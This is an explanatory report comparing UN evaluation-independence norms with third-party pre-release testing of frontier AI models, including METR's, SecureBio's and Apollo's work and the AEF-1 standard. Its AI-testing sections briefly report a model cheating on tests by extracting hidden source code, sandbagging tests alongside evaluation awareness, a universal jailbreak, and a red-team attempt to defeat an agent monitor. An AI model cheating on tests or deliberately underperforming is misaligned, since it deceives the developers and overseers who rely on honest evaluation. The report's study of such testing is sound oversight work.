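# UN evaluator independence norms applied to third-party testing of frontier AI models before release

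## What are UN evaluation and pre-release testing of AI models?

The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG) is a professional network of the offices that evaluate the work of UN departments, specialised agencies, funds and programmes. It sets common norms for these offices, including norms that separate the people who evaluate a programme from those who run it. Some companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have a similar but newer practice of letting an outside organisation test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. Readers of UN evaluations and AI test reports both have to decide how far to trust an assessment that the assessed organisation helped to arrange.

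### How the UN evaluates its own work

UNEG adopted its first norms in 2005, and its members unanimously agreed the present version, *Norms and Standards for Evaluation*, in Geneva in April 2016. It defines an evaluation as an assessment, "conducted as systematically and impartially as possible", of nearly anything a UN body does, such as a project, a strategy, a policy or a whole sector of work. Evaluators look at what the activity achieved, including unintended effects, and try to explain why. They trace the results chain, the steps by which money and effort should lead to some change in people's lives, and judge the work by criteria such as relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. For a vaccination programme, they would find out whether the clinics opened, children received their doses and fewer of them fell ill, and then whether the programme or something else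 accounts for the change.

UNEG gives evaluation two purposes, accountability and learning. An evaluation should make managers answer for how they used their mandate and money, and help improve the rest of the programme or the next one. These purposes can conflict, since a manager who expects a public verdict has less reason to talk frankly about what went wrong. UNEG does not rank them, but it asks whoever commissions an evaluation to intend from the start to use it.

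Usually, an agency's central evaluation office decides what to evaluate, and its head commissions the work. The office's staff or hired consultants carry it out. The head then sends the report to the agency's governing body (the board of member states that management answers to), the chief executive, or both, and publishes it. Management writes a formal reply. Country offices and programme units may also commission their own evaluations, which UNEG calls decentralised.

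UN evaluators work for, or under contract to, the agency whose programme they judge, so their independence is largely a matter of separation within one institution. UNEG relies on its members' consent to its norms, which they commit to putting into effect "progressively", and it concedes that an agency's size and resources limit what is possible.

### One model, from agreement to release

METR is an American nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do without a person guiding each step. Its test of Claude Opus 5.5, which the developer Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, followed a fairly typical process.

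METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an agreement and without pay. The evaluation covered AI research and development, specifically whether the model could speed up the work of building further AI models. Testers worry that such a speed-up could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's own policies, or whether it was aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intend.

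Anthropic then gave METR access to the model for ten business days through an API, which let METR's software send prompts and receive answers. The version that a tester receives varies. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received from OpenAI both the final version and a "railfree" one (the name suggests a model without its usual guardrails), along with the raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR formed its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September from a snapshot that it elsewhere labels "early". METR (2026) published that view when Anthropic released the model on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

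METR ran five tasks on Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated arguments to test how well the model reasons about concepts. Tasks like these can be the smaller part of the evidence. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks earlier, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran its own tests to complement these.

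Sometimes the tests yield no usable number. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

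After testing Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic reviewed and edited before METR signed off on the final text. The summary appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, and METR also posted it. The card and the post are both dated the day of the release. Similarly, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

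Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its own finding that the model remains far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. That may well be accurate. But Anthropic made the release decision itself, and METR did not intend its evidence to verify compliance with any threshold, though someone who reads only the system card's summary could easily take it for that kind of check.

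### Who counts as a third party

Auditors sort checks by who performs them. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, the tester has a business tie to the developer, as a contractor or a prospective customer. A third-party tester is independent of both developer and customer and has no stake in the outcome. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made the long-standing case for third parties in a keynote at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes her as saying that the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

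Developers use the term "third party" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, describes three jobs that outside assessors do. For confirmation, they rerun the developer's tests or check its methods and reasoning. For robustness, they apply methods of their own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards. For supplementation, they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal assessment. The Forum counts supplementation as third-party assessment, although it is a contractor's job and, on a strict reading, second-party work. METR's tests are harder to classify. METR takes no payment and draws its own conclusions, but it works under an agreement with the company it is testing, and some auditors would reserve "third party" for people who have no contract with the company.

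It is more useful here to define independence by what evaluators have the power to do than by what they are called. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgment on method and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds the practical conditions that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and can sustain their work over time. By this definition, independence comes in degrees, and a tester may meet some of the conditions but not others.

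Few organisations do this work. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce studies model behaviour, including how chatbots respond to people in mental distress. Governments also have testers, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is among the most active. It belongs to an international network of such institutes and reports that the network's members have completed a first joint guidance document to support third-party evaluators.

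OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of what these groups find. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Apollo tested whether the same model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn things. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those runs and none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, so its correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they seem.

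Nearly all of this testing depends on the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. Only the developer has a model before release, so a tester who wants to avoid involving the developer has to wait until the model is released.

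### AEF-1, a standard the testers wrote

Some testing organisations have tried to set the terms on which they work with developers. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organisations, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which consists of a standard and a checklist totalling about 19 pages. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard's early users also helped to make it. The Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as adopters, and SecureBio says it helped to write the standard.

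AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, and a tester goes through its checklist for each report. UNEG's norms also cover how an agency sets up, staffs and funds its evaluation office. SecureBio, whose recent pre-release testing includes GPT-5.6 Sol, has described what it does under each of AEF-1's five provisions, which makes them easier to understand.

The first provision concerns access and resources. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a tester must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model and should ideally see its internal workings, with enough computing power and time to explore it thoroughly. OpenAI reports that in a hacking test by UK AISI, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. SecureBio asks for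 a snapshot of the model as close as possible to the product that users will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for one without safety filters or safety training, to learn what an attacker could do after getting round them. SecureBio discloses in its public reports which versions it had, and says so there if its access was too limited for a sound judgment.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which sharply criticizes the standard's rules on conflicts of interest, quotes their central clause: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The tester must also disclose potential conflicts, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the conditions also cover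 contingent pay and recusal, the withdrawal of a person with a conflict. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no payment. It discloses which, and it accepts no money that depends on the result.

Analytic autonomy, the third provision, leaves the choice of methods and the presentation of results to the tester. SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and wording in its own public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. Anthropic had a larger role in the Opus 5.5 summary, which appeared in its system card rather than in the tester's own report. It could edit the text, although METR had to approve the result. Because a system card is the developer's document, SecureBio tries to publish its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings are not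 taken out of context.

The fourth provision is transparency about methods and results. SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, the settings, tools and agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model act over many steps) it used, the scores, and the period of access. It has also committed to saying which tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Readers need these details because the same model can score very differently in a different set-up, as OpenAI's playbook also stresses.

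The last provision, on sensitive information, limits the other four. A full account of what a model got right in a biosecurity test could help someone build a weapon. SecureBio withholds such material after checking it against a set of topics that models ought to refuse, or after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. It also withholds protected intellectual property. Developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio cuts something, it indicates whether the cut materially affects its conclusions, which helps readers, although they still have to trust SecureBio's assessment.

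SecureBio adds several rules of its own, mostly to keep the test from leaking to the model. It keeps one set of questions private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It also includes canary strings, unusual marker phrases that reveal whether the test has leaked into public text. Companies get summary scores without the answers, and their contracts forbid them to train on any part of the test. UN evaluation has only a weak counterpart to this problem, in that programme managers can learn what evaluators like to see.

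AEF-1 is voluntary. In the September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum treats it as one example of the conditions that credible evaluation needs, and wants such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

### Judging results and judging a launch

A UN evaluation usually judges a programme that is under way or finished, so evaluators can read its accounts, interview its staff and check whether people's lives improved. A pre-release test informs a decision to launch a model that has no public users yet, so the tester has to use the model's performance in tests to judge what people might later do with it, or what it might do by itself. OpenAI's playbook sorts the claims that tests support into three groups, none of which concerns results in UNEG's sense: that a model has some capability, that a safeguard withstands some attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal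 conditions.

UN evaluators and AI testers therefore tend to make different mistakes. A UN evaluator may credit a programme with a change that would have happened anyway, while an AI tester may fail to draw out an ability that the model has. OpenAI calls this a measurement failure when better tools or a larger budget would have avoided it. A late UN evaluation still has some use for budgets and plans, but a pre-release test that arrives after the launch has missed its purpose. A developer who waits for the test loses sales and perhaps ground to competitors. This is one reason to expect AI testers to face more time pressure than most UN evaluators.

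Some testing already looks more like UN evaluation, in that it examines a company's continuing practices and isn't tied to a model's release. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include reviews of Anthropic's periodic risk reports and a three-week attempt, made with a Redwood Research employee, to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In January 2025, METR had argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released to the public.

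Writers on AI auditing usually draw on other fields. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, points to independent audits in finance, clinical trials in medicine and safety testing in aviation. Dave and colleagues also discuss clinical trials and aviation, where mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information more stable than private incentives would. Many proposals in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) build on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Medicine and aviation are closer than the UN to pre-release AI testing in their timing, because drugs and aircraft must pass tests before they are sold. But a regulator can refuse to approve a drug, whereas METR could not block Opus 5.5 and UN evaluators cannot stop a programme. Both UN evaluators and AI testers depend on the files and staff of the organisation they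 are judging, and their reports have an effect only if somebody else acts on them.

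## What separation do the UN norms require, and why?

The UNEG norms are meant to stop the people who run a programme from controlling those who evaluate it. They cover where the evaluation office sits in the agency, who appoints its head, who controls its budget, who may join an evaluation team and who decides whether to publish. The office stays inside the agency. UNEG counts evaluation among an agency's "governance and management functions" and asks that it be independent of the "other" management functions.

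### The 2016 text and its predecessor

The 2016 document has ten general norms, which apply to every evaluation, and four institutional norms about how an agency should govern its evaluation office. A longer set of standards explains how to follow both. Norm 3 gives the basic argument for separation, which is that an evaluation has to be credible, and credibility depends on independence, impartiality and a rigorous method. Norm 4 covers independence, Norm 5 covers impartiality, and Norm 13 covers the duties of the governing body and the chief executive.

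UNEG (2016) is still in force, and its rules on independence are unchanged. In February 2025 UNEG's annual meeting approved an addendum containing a norm and standard on environmental and social impacts. The new norm is numbered 11, a number the 2016 text already used for a different norm. The old numbers remain in use, for example in UNEG's synthesis of decentralized evaluation in 12 UN bodies, which cites Norms 11, 13 and 14 in their 2016 sense.

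UNEG's *Norms for Evaluation in the UN System* (2005) told agencies to separate evaluation from other management functions and to let evaluators submit their reports directly to the appropriate decision-makers. The 2016 version distinguished organizational from behavioural independence and made the central evaluation office responsible for setting its own agenda. Governing bodies, agency heads and heads of evaluation shared the duty to make findings public under the 2005 norms, whereas the 2016 version lets the head of evaluation publish them directly. The 2005 version is still useful because it sometimes gives reasons that the 2016 version omits.

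UNEG wrote the norms for evaluations, which it distinguishes from appraisals. An appraisal assesses the potential value of an undertaking before anyone has decided to go ahead with it. Testing an AI model before release is closer to an appraisal, at least in its timing.

### Agenda, money, reporting line and data

Under Norm 4, organizational independence requires the central evaluation office to be separate from management, set the evaluation agenda, have adequate resources, and send its reports directly to the relevant decision-makers. UNEG's one general reason for these rules is that independence lets evaluators be impartial and free from undue pressure. It mostly doesn't say what a manager might do if a given rule were missing, so readers have to infer the threat each rule addresses.

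Norm 4 gives the evaluation office control of the agenda, probably to stop managers from choosing the questions. A manager could steer evaluators towards programmes that are going well, or have them count how many teachers an agency trained without asking whether pupils learned more. However, the office's control isn't complete, because under Standard 1.3 the governing body "and/or management" should review and endorse the evaluation plan. Where management alone endorses it, managers can delay or trim the agenda.

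The norms protect the evaluation office's money in a similar way. Norm 13 makes the governing body, the chief executive or both responsible for funding the office adequately, and leaves the management of its staff and budget to the head of evaluation. UNEG's stated reason is that the head should be able to hire qualified evaluators. The rule also helps prevent a manager from punishing a critical report by freezing a post or refusing a travel budget. Standard 1.1 adds that the agency should earmark the money, which makes it harder to divert quietly during the year. Someone above the office still sets the total, however, and can cut it.

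Standard 1.1 also calls for the head of evaluation to report directly to the governing body "and/or" the chief executive. UNEG's stated reason is that this makes an independent and impartial process easier. A report that passes through several layers of management can be delayed, softened or blocked.

The "and/or" leaves a large gap because it lets an office report only to the chief executive, the most senior manager, who answers for every programme in the agency. Such an office is separate from programme managers but not from the top of management. The Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body for the UN system, examined this in a study of 28 organisations. *Analysis of the evaluation function in the United Nations system* (Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas, 2014) reports that interviewees saw no tampering where reports went through the head of the organisation. The two inspectors were still uneasy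 because an arrangement that relies on one chief executive's goodwill may not last under the next.

A manager can also do a lot of damage to an evaluation by withholding information. In the 2016 text, independence "underpins" evaluators' free access to information. This is odd, because managers often tell more to colleagues in their own chain of command than to outsiders. UNEG's 2005 wording was that independence should not impinge on access, which acknowledges that separation may reduce it. Norm 4 has no procedure for dealing with a refusal, but an evaluator within a UN agency who can't get the files can take the matter to the chief executive, who is also the manager's boss, or mention the refusal in a report to the governing body.

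### Appointments and careers

Behavioural independence is the ability to evaluate without undue influence "by any party", which would include donors and host governments as well as managers. UNEG names the main threat, harm to evaluators' careers, and says they must be able to work and speak freely without it. Norm 13 makes the governing body, the chief executive or both responsible for that freedom, which is an awkward duty for a chief executive whom an evaluation has offended.

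The norms contain little about how to protect evaluators' careers, so agencies have to work out the details. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas recommended that the head of evaluation serve a single term of five to seven years, with no renewal and no later job in the organisation. They argued that the head of the organisation usually grants renewals, which is a problem if the head of evaluation wants to stay. The five-year minimum also gives a new head time to learn how the organisation works, and someone recruited from outside needs five years of service to benefit from the UN pension fund.

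At that time, the evaluation head at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) could serve two four-year terms, and the inspectors asked UNDP's governing body, the Executive Board, to reconsider. UNDP's evaluation policy for 2025–2030 (UNDP, 2025) limits the director of its Independent Evaluation Office to one seven-year term and bars the director from returning to UNDP afterwards. UNDP cannot dismiss the director for public statements made in the course of the job, but it can do so for poor performance or misconduct after consulting the board. Because the board doesn't have to consent, an administrator who wanted to remove a critic would presumably cite poor performance.

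Deciding who should appoint the head of evaluation is harder. Under Norm 13, the governing body, the chief executive or both appoint someone professionally competent. The obvious danger is that they choose someone loyal who will favour them without being pressured. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas thought that neither chief executives nor member states choose without political bias. For heads of internal oversight, the Joint Inspection Unit had earlier recommended a widely publicised vacancy, the governing body's prior consent to the appointment, and dismissal only for just cause and with that body's consent. UNDP's rules partly match these recommendations. Its chief executive, the Administrator, makes the appointment after consulting the Board and considering the advice of an audit and evaluation committee, and UNDP must disclose the selection criteria and process to the Board's bureau in writing.

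These safeguards mainly protect the head of the evaluation office. At UNDP, the director makes the final choice of the office's staff, which should stop programme managers from planting people there. But the ban on returning covers only the director, and a mid-career evaluator may well hope for a next job in one of the bureaux that the office evaluates. UNEG's norm protects that person too in principle, but it is hard to show that someone missed a promotion because of a report.

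### Who may join an evaluation team

Under Norm 5, members of an evaluation team must not have been directly responsible for the policy, design or management of what they evaluate, or expect to be "in the near future". Someone who designed a school-meals programme can't evaluate it, and neither can someone who is about to take it over.

The 2016 text gives no specific reason for this rule. UNEG's 2005 norms put it under independence, as a way to avoid conflicts of interest and undue pressure. Past managers would be judging their own decisions, which few people do harshly. Future managers could be biased in either direction. They may want to avoid a quarrel with the staff they are about to lead, or they may prefer a bleak report that makes their own results look better.

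Norm 5 covers only direct responsibility, and UNEG doesn't define "the near future". It also doesn't address a consultant who has never managed a UN programme but depends on the agency for the next contract. Such a consultant is covered only by the general duty in Standard 3.2 to avoid conflicts of interest and the requirement in Standard 4.8 to select evaluators through an open and competitive process. UNEG also warns against hiring external evaluators who have strong professional opinions about the subject. If the team needs such an expert, it should use that person as an adviser and check their views against other evidence. UNDP's rule for evaluations that its programme units commission is a bit wider than Norm 5, because it excludes any staff member who benefits from association with the programme as well as anyone responsible for it.

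Separation also limits what evaluators may do. UNEG's 2005 norms allowed them to help programme staff design something that would be easy to evaluate later, but only "in an advisory capacity", to safeguard independence. UNDP's evaluation director alerts senior management to emerging problems but takes no part in the decisions that follow. Otherwise the evaluation office would eventually have to evaluate choices it had helped make.

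### Publishing the report and answering it

Norm 4 lets the head of evaluation publish reports directly, because a manager who can't influence an evaluation may still try to suppress it. Under Standard 1.5, each agency should also have a disclosure policy that makes its evaluation plans, terms of reference (the document that sets an evaluation's purpose and questions), reports and management responses public. UNEG's stated reason for this policy is public accountability.

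Some material has to stay confidential, such as private information about the people evaluators interviewed. The disclosure policy should specify when material can be withheld, and the governing body should agree to those conditions beforehand. UNEG doesn't explain why the agreement must come first, but it seems to prevent a manager who has just read a damaging report from coming up with a new reason for secrecy.

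Managers can also ignore a report after it comes out. Standard 1.4 requires management to respond formally to each evaluation, stating whether it agrees with each recommendation and why. Management may reject a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons publicly. For those it accepts, it has to list concrete, verifiable and time-bound actions and say who will carry them out. The agency should then have a way to check that management has responded, that the promised actions are adequate and that they happen. The governing body oversees this follow-up, although management may oversee actions that fall to units within the organisation.

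The norms forbid "undue" influence without defining it, and they allow a good deal of influence. UNEG wants evaluators to consult stakeholders about the design, the preliminary findings and the recommendations, and some stakeholders may join a steering group that guides the evaluation. The final quality check in Standard 5.3 includes whether recommendations "are likely to be accepted and implemented". There is a sensible case for this, since a proposal that no manager will adopt does little good, and programme staff often know about mistakes that an outsider would miss. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas worried that an office could become so independent that it is isolated from the organisation it should serve. But consultation also gives managers a chance to persuade evaluators to soften their conclusions, and an evaluator who wants a high acceptance rate can get one by recommending smaller changes.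 UNEG largely leaves evaluators to judge whether a comment is a correction or pressure.

### How much should an agency spend?

An evaluation office can have a perfect reporting line and still lack the money to do its work. UNEG's benchmark for evaluation funding is 0.5 to 3.0 per cent of organisational expenditure, or $5 million to $30 million for an agency that spends $1 billion a year. Small agencies should expect to spend a larger share, because some of an evaluation office's costs are much the same whatever the agency's size.

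UNEG attributes the range to the Joint Inspection Unit's 2014 study, and says that the Unit "concluded" that organisations should consider it. The study's inspectors, Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas, were more tentative. They wrote that "the general view" was that the range is "worth consideration", depending on an organisation's mandate, its size and the types of evaluation it does. They don't say whose view this was, but the passage begins with the concerns of heads of evaluation, who would naturally like larger budgets. The inspectors did not calculate the range from the cost of doing evaluations well. They complained that existing targets lacked a sound financial basis, and noted that UN-Women, the UN Population Fund and the World Health Organization had all settled on roughly 3 per cent of programme budgets despite their different sizes. So the benchmark is better read as a rough professional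 opinion than as an estimate of what independence costs.

It was still well above what central evaluation offices received, which averaged about 0.3 per cent of their organisations' expenditure. The inspectors considered this level inadequate.

UNDP now aims to spend 1 per cent of its programme resources on evaluation each year, with 0.3 percentage points going to the Independent Evaluation Office and the rest to evaluations by programme units. These percentages aren't directly comparable with UNEG's, because programme resources are smaller than an organisation's total spending. The office is more firmly protected by having the Executive Board approve its budget every two years, since the spending target is only an aim.

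### Decentralized evaluations

Country offices, regional bureaux and technical departments evaluate much of their own work. In ten organisations that Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas examined more closely, these units produced over 640 decentralized evaluation reports a year. On average, 64% of the reports dealt with outputs (what a project delivered) and 10% with outcomes (what changed as a result).

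Evaluations run by a programme unit have weaker separation because the unit plans the evaluation, hires the evaluator and approves the report. The inspectors concluded that these evaluations are not structurally independent even when an outside consultant writes them, since the programme managers still have final approval. The inspectors made an exception for cases where another credible and independent body controls the planning and issues the report.

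Under Standard 4.3, whoever commissions an evaluation approves any changes to its terms of reference. This is usually the head of evaluation in a central evaluation, but in a decentralized one it is the unit whose work is being evaluated. That unit could therefore drop an inconvenient question halfway through without breaking the standard.

UN evaluation began largely as self-evaluation. Supporters of this approach expected it to give project staff quick feedback, make managers more willing to act on findings they had helped to produce, and cost less than a separate system. These arguments are good when the purpose is learning but much weaker when it is accountability. According to Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas, many decentralized evaluations now exist because a donor requires them as a condition of funding. An outside reader would most want some distance between the author and the manager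 in those evaluations.

To compensate, UNDP requires its programme units to use independent external consultants, publish the evaluations and respond to the recommendations. The Independent Evaluation Office assesses the quality of the reports and gives the Executive Board the results every year. This may discourage sloppy or flattering work, but the assessment comes after the unit has chosen the consultant and the questions, so a competent evaluation can still avoid the most important issue.

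UNEG's synthesis reviews decentralized evaluation under six themes and links most of them to particular norms. Those norms include impartiality and transparency, but not independence (Norm 4). The omission seems realistic, since a consultant working for a programme's manager can be fair-minded but can't be organizationally independent of that manager.

### Aid donors and development banks

UNEG's 2005 norms list among their sources the evaluation principles of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of aid-giving governments, and the evaluation policies of international financial institutions. Under the committee's 1991 principles, donors should keep evaluation separate from making aid policy and from delivering and managing aid. The stated reason is that managers have a conflict of interest when they alone evaluate their own activities. UNEG's position is similar but more detailed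 about budgets and careers.

The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a joint body of the World Bank and other multilateral development banks, has four criteria for independence: organizational independence, behavioural independence, protection from outside interference and avoidance of conflicts of interest. UNEG also uses the first two terms. The banks are stricter in two respects. Their evaluation offices generally report to the board, whereas UNEG also accepts an office that reports only to the chief executive. Their conflict-of-interest criteria include financial and family ties and looking for a job with the programme, while Norm 5 covers only responsibility for the programme.

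### From plan to management response at UNDP

UNDP's procedures show how the rules apply together. Suppose the Independent Evaluation Office wants to conduct a thematic evaluation of UNDP's work on energy across many countries. The director consults UNDP management and then puts the topic into a multi-year plan, which goes to the Executive Board for approval with a costed programme of work. Norm 4's rule on the agenda and Norm 13's rule on resources apply at this stage. Management can argue against the topic, but the Board decides whether to approve it.

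The office then chooses a team, leaving out anyone who has run the energy programmes or expects to, as Norm 5 requires. The Administrator must ensure that the team has "unfettered access" to the data it needs. During the work, the office shares its design and methods with the people it is evaluating, who have a right to respond. The director has the final say on the report's content and release.

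Standards 1.4 and 1.5 apply once the report is finished. UNDP publishes it, and management drafts a response that sets deadlines and names the units responsible. The report and the response go to the Board together, so that its members don't have to rely on management's account of the findings. Each year UNDP reports to the Board on what it has done, and the evaluation office reviews that report. This review is useful because a manager can easily call an action complete when little has changed.

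Management has more influence over the order in which single country programmes are evaluated. UNDP evaluates every country programme at least once in two programme cycles and gives priority to complex, volatile or strategically important countries. The evaluation office decides the order "in close collaboration and discussion" with the regional bureau, which supervises those same programmes. Consulting the bureau is practical because it knows which countries are in crisis and when a new programme is due, but the bureau also has an interest in which programmes are evaluated first.

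A recent review of UNDP's evaluation policy went through most of these steps. Independent reviewers examined the policy and made recommendations. Because the review concerned the work of both UNDP management and the Independent Evaluation Office, they wrote the response together. The Executive Board received the review and the response at its first regular session of 2025. Under the policy, the office's director manages any revision at the Board's request and in consultation with management. The office, which normally evaluates others, therefore helped respond to its own reviewers and revise the rules that govern it. The Board had the final decision and approved the revised policy on 28 August 2025 (UNDP, 2025). The next review is due in 2029, and UNDP's audit and evaluation committee will oversee the choice of reviewers.

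## How well has the separation worked inside the UN?

Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas compared UN bodies and named UNDP and the World Food Programme as the two with the most complete arrangements for independence. They thought many other agencies had adopted UNEG's norms mechanically, without adapting them to the organisation. No outside body can force an agency to improve. UNEG's members have promised only to move towards full adherence, and they track their progress through self-assessments, peer reviews and occasional inspections.

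### How agencies check compliance

*Self-Assessment Maturity Matrix for UN Evaluation Functions*, by Spilsbury, Farice and colleagues, breaks the fourteen norms of 2016 into 53 criteria. An evaluation office rates itself from 1 to 8 on each, using short descriptions of the levels. Five criteria concern independence: where the office sits, who controls its reports, who controls its work programme, whether staff give evaluators the information they need, and how the office reports to member states. On access to information, an office gets a 3 or 4 if the agency has a formal rule but evaluators often struggle to reach people or documents, and a 7 or 8 if evaluators meet no obstacles.

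The top ratings for independence require more than the norms do. To score a 7 or 8, an agency's evaluation office must report to the governing body, not just to the chief executive, and that body must approve the evaluation plan. An agency can therefore comply with UNEG's norms and still get a middling score.

The ratings for undue influence are less convincing. An office scores 1 or 2 if it can cite many examples of agency staff interfering with evaluations, and 7 or 8 if it knows of none. An office that keeps no record of pressure, or has grown used to it, would get a high score.

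Fellow evaluators can check these scores through peer review. UNEG (2023) counts 23 peer reviews of UN evaluation offices since 2005. The standard review has a panel of three to five people, typically a head of evaluation and a senior evaluator from other UN bodies, a member of the aid donors' evaluation network, and a consultant who does much of the detailed analysis. UNEG also offers two lighter versions that start from the office's self-assessment, with a visit either by two senior evaluators for three or four days or by a consultant for five to seven. Neither leaves much time to look beyond the office's own evidence, which UNEG admits may be skewed towards good news.

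UNEG starts a peer review when the head of the evaluation office asks for one. This suits a service that offers professional advice, but it is a poor way to detect chief executives who keep their evaluation offices weak, because the heads of those offices may never request one. The panel members also run or work in offices that may later need a favourable review. UNEG concedes that outsiders may expect peers to be less critical. It considers an independent external evaluation, in which a separate committee hires outside consultants, to be more independent. The International Labour Organization (ILO), UNDP and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) have each had one.

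UNEG also thinks that the full peer review may not suit small evaluation offices, which lack the staff and money to host a panel. That is reasonable, but Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas found that small organisations generally had less developed evaluation functions than large ones, so the least thorough reviews are likely to go to the offices that most need scrutiny.

The General Assembly recognises the Joint Inspection Unit as the UN's only independent external oversight body with a system-wide mandate. The Unit can recommend changes but not order them. For the 2014 study, its inspectors themselves rated 24 central evaluation offices against 66 indicators and sent each organisation its results. Some organisations then worked on the weaknesses or rewrote their evaluation policies, so an outside assessment can have some effect even when the assessor cannot enforce it.

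### What the inspectors found

The inspectors assessed the agencies in 2013, after the agencies had signed up to the 2005 norms. Independence scored highest of the five components of evaluation they examined, but it was still only average by their standards.

About a quarter of the central evaluation offices probably fell well below an acceptable level of independence, but the study's figures are inconsistent. Its summary lists two organisations at a high level, 16 above average, six at average and six well below an acceptable level. That makes 30, but only 24 organisations had a central evaluation office. The figures in the main text are probably correct. It lists 12 above average and six at average, which would leave six at the bottom.

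Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas saw progress in evaluators' integrity, their access to information and stakeholder involvement. They found weaknesses in how the head of evaluation was appointed, the head's term of office and how the budget was set. Evaluators mostly behaved independently, even though these arrangements gave managers ample means to stop them. The inspectors gave much of the credit for this independence to the evaluators' own standards and to senior managers who protected the evaluators.

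In every organisation, the chief executive appointed the head of evaluation, in some cases with input from the governing body. Only the UN Secretariat, UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) limited the head to a single term and barred them from returning to the organisation afterwards. In 14 others, the head served under ordinary staff rules and could move to another job in the same agency.

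Thirteen evaluation offices operated within the office of the chief executive. Six of these had no independence in reporting: those of the UN Environment Programme, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UN-Habitat, the International Trade Centre, the International Maritime Organization and UNRWA, the relief agency for Palestinian refugees. ICAO's office had only limited independence in reporting, despite a strict single-term limit for its head.

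The inspectors had trouble deciding what counts as an independent reporting line. In one passage they credit FAO's evaluation office with a direct line to the governing body, but in another they write that FAO's head of evaluation had "practically no independence in reporting". Counts of independent offices, including the ones above, therefore deserve some caution.

Separate offices did seem to have more money and staff time for evaluation. They received 0.33% of their organisation's spending on average, against 0.14% for offices shared with audit and investigation. Their staff spent 73% of their time producing and improving evaluation reports, against 55% in the shared offices. The size of the organisation probably doesn't explain the funding gap, because small organisations spend a larger share on evaluation and many of the weaker, shared offices belong to small organisations. But an agency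 that values evaluation may well give it both a separate office and a decent budget, in which case the separation didn't cause the higher funding.

The inspectors had little evidence about whether anyone abused these arrangements, apart from interviewees' assurances that chief executives did not tamper with reports.

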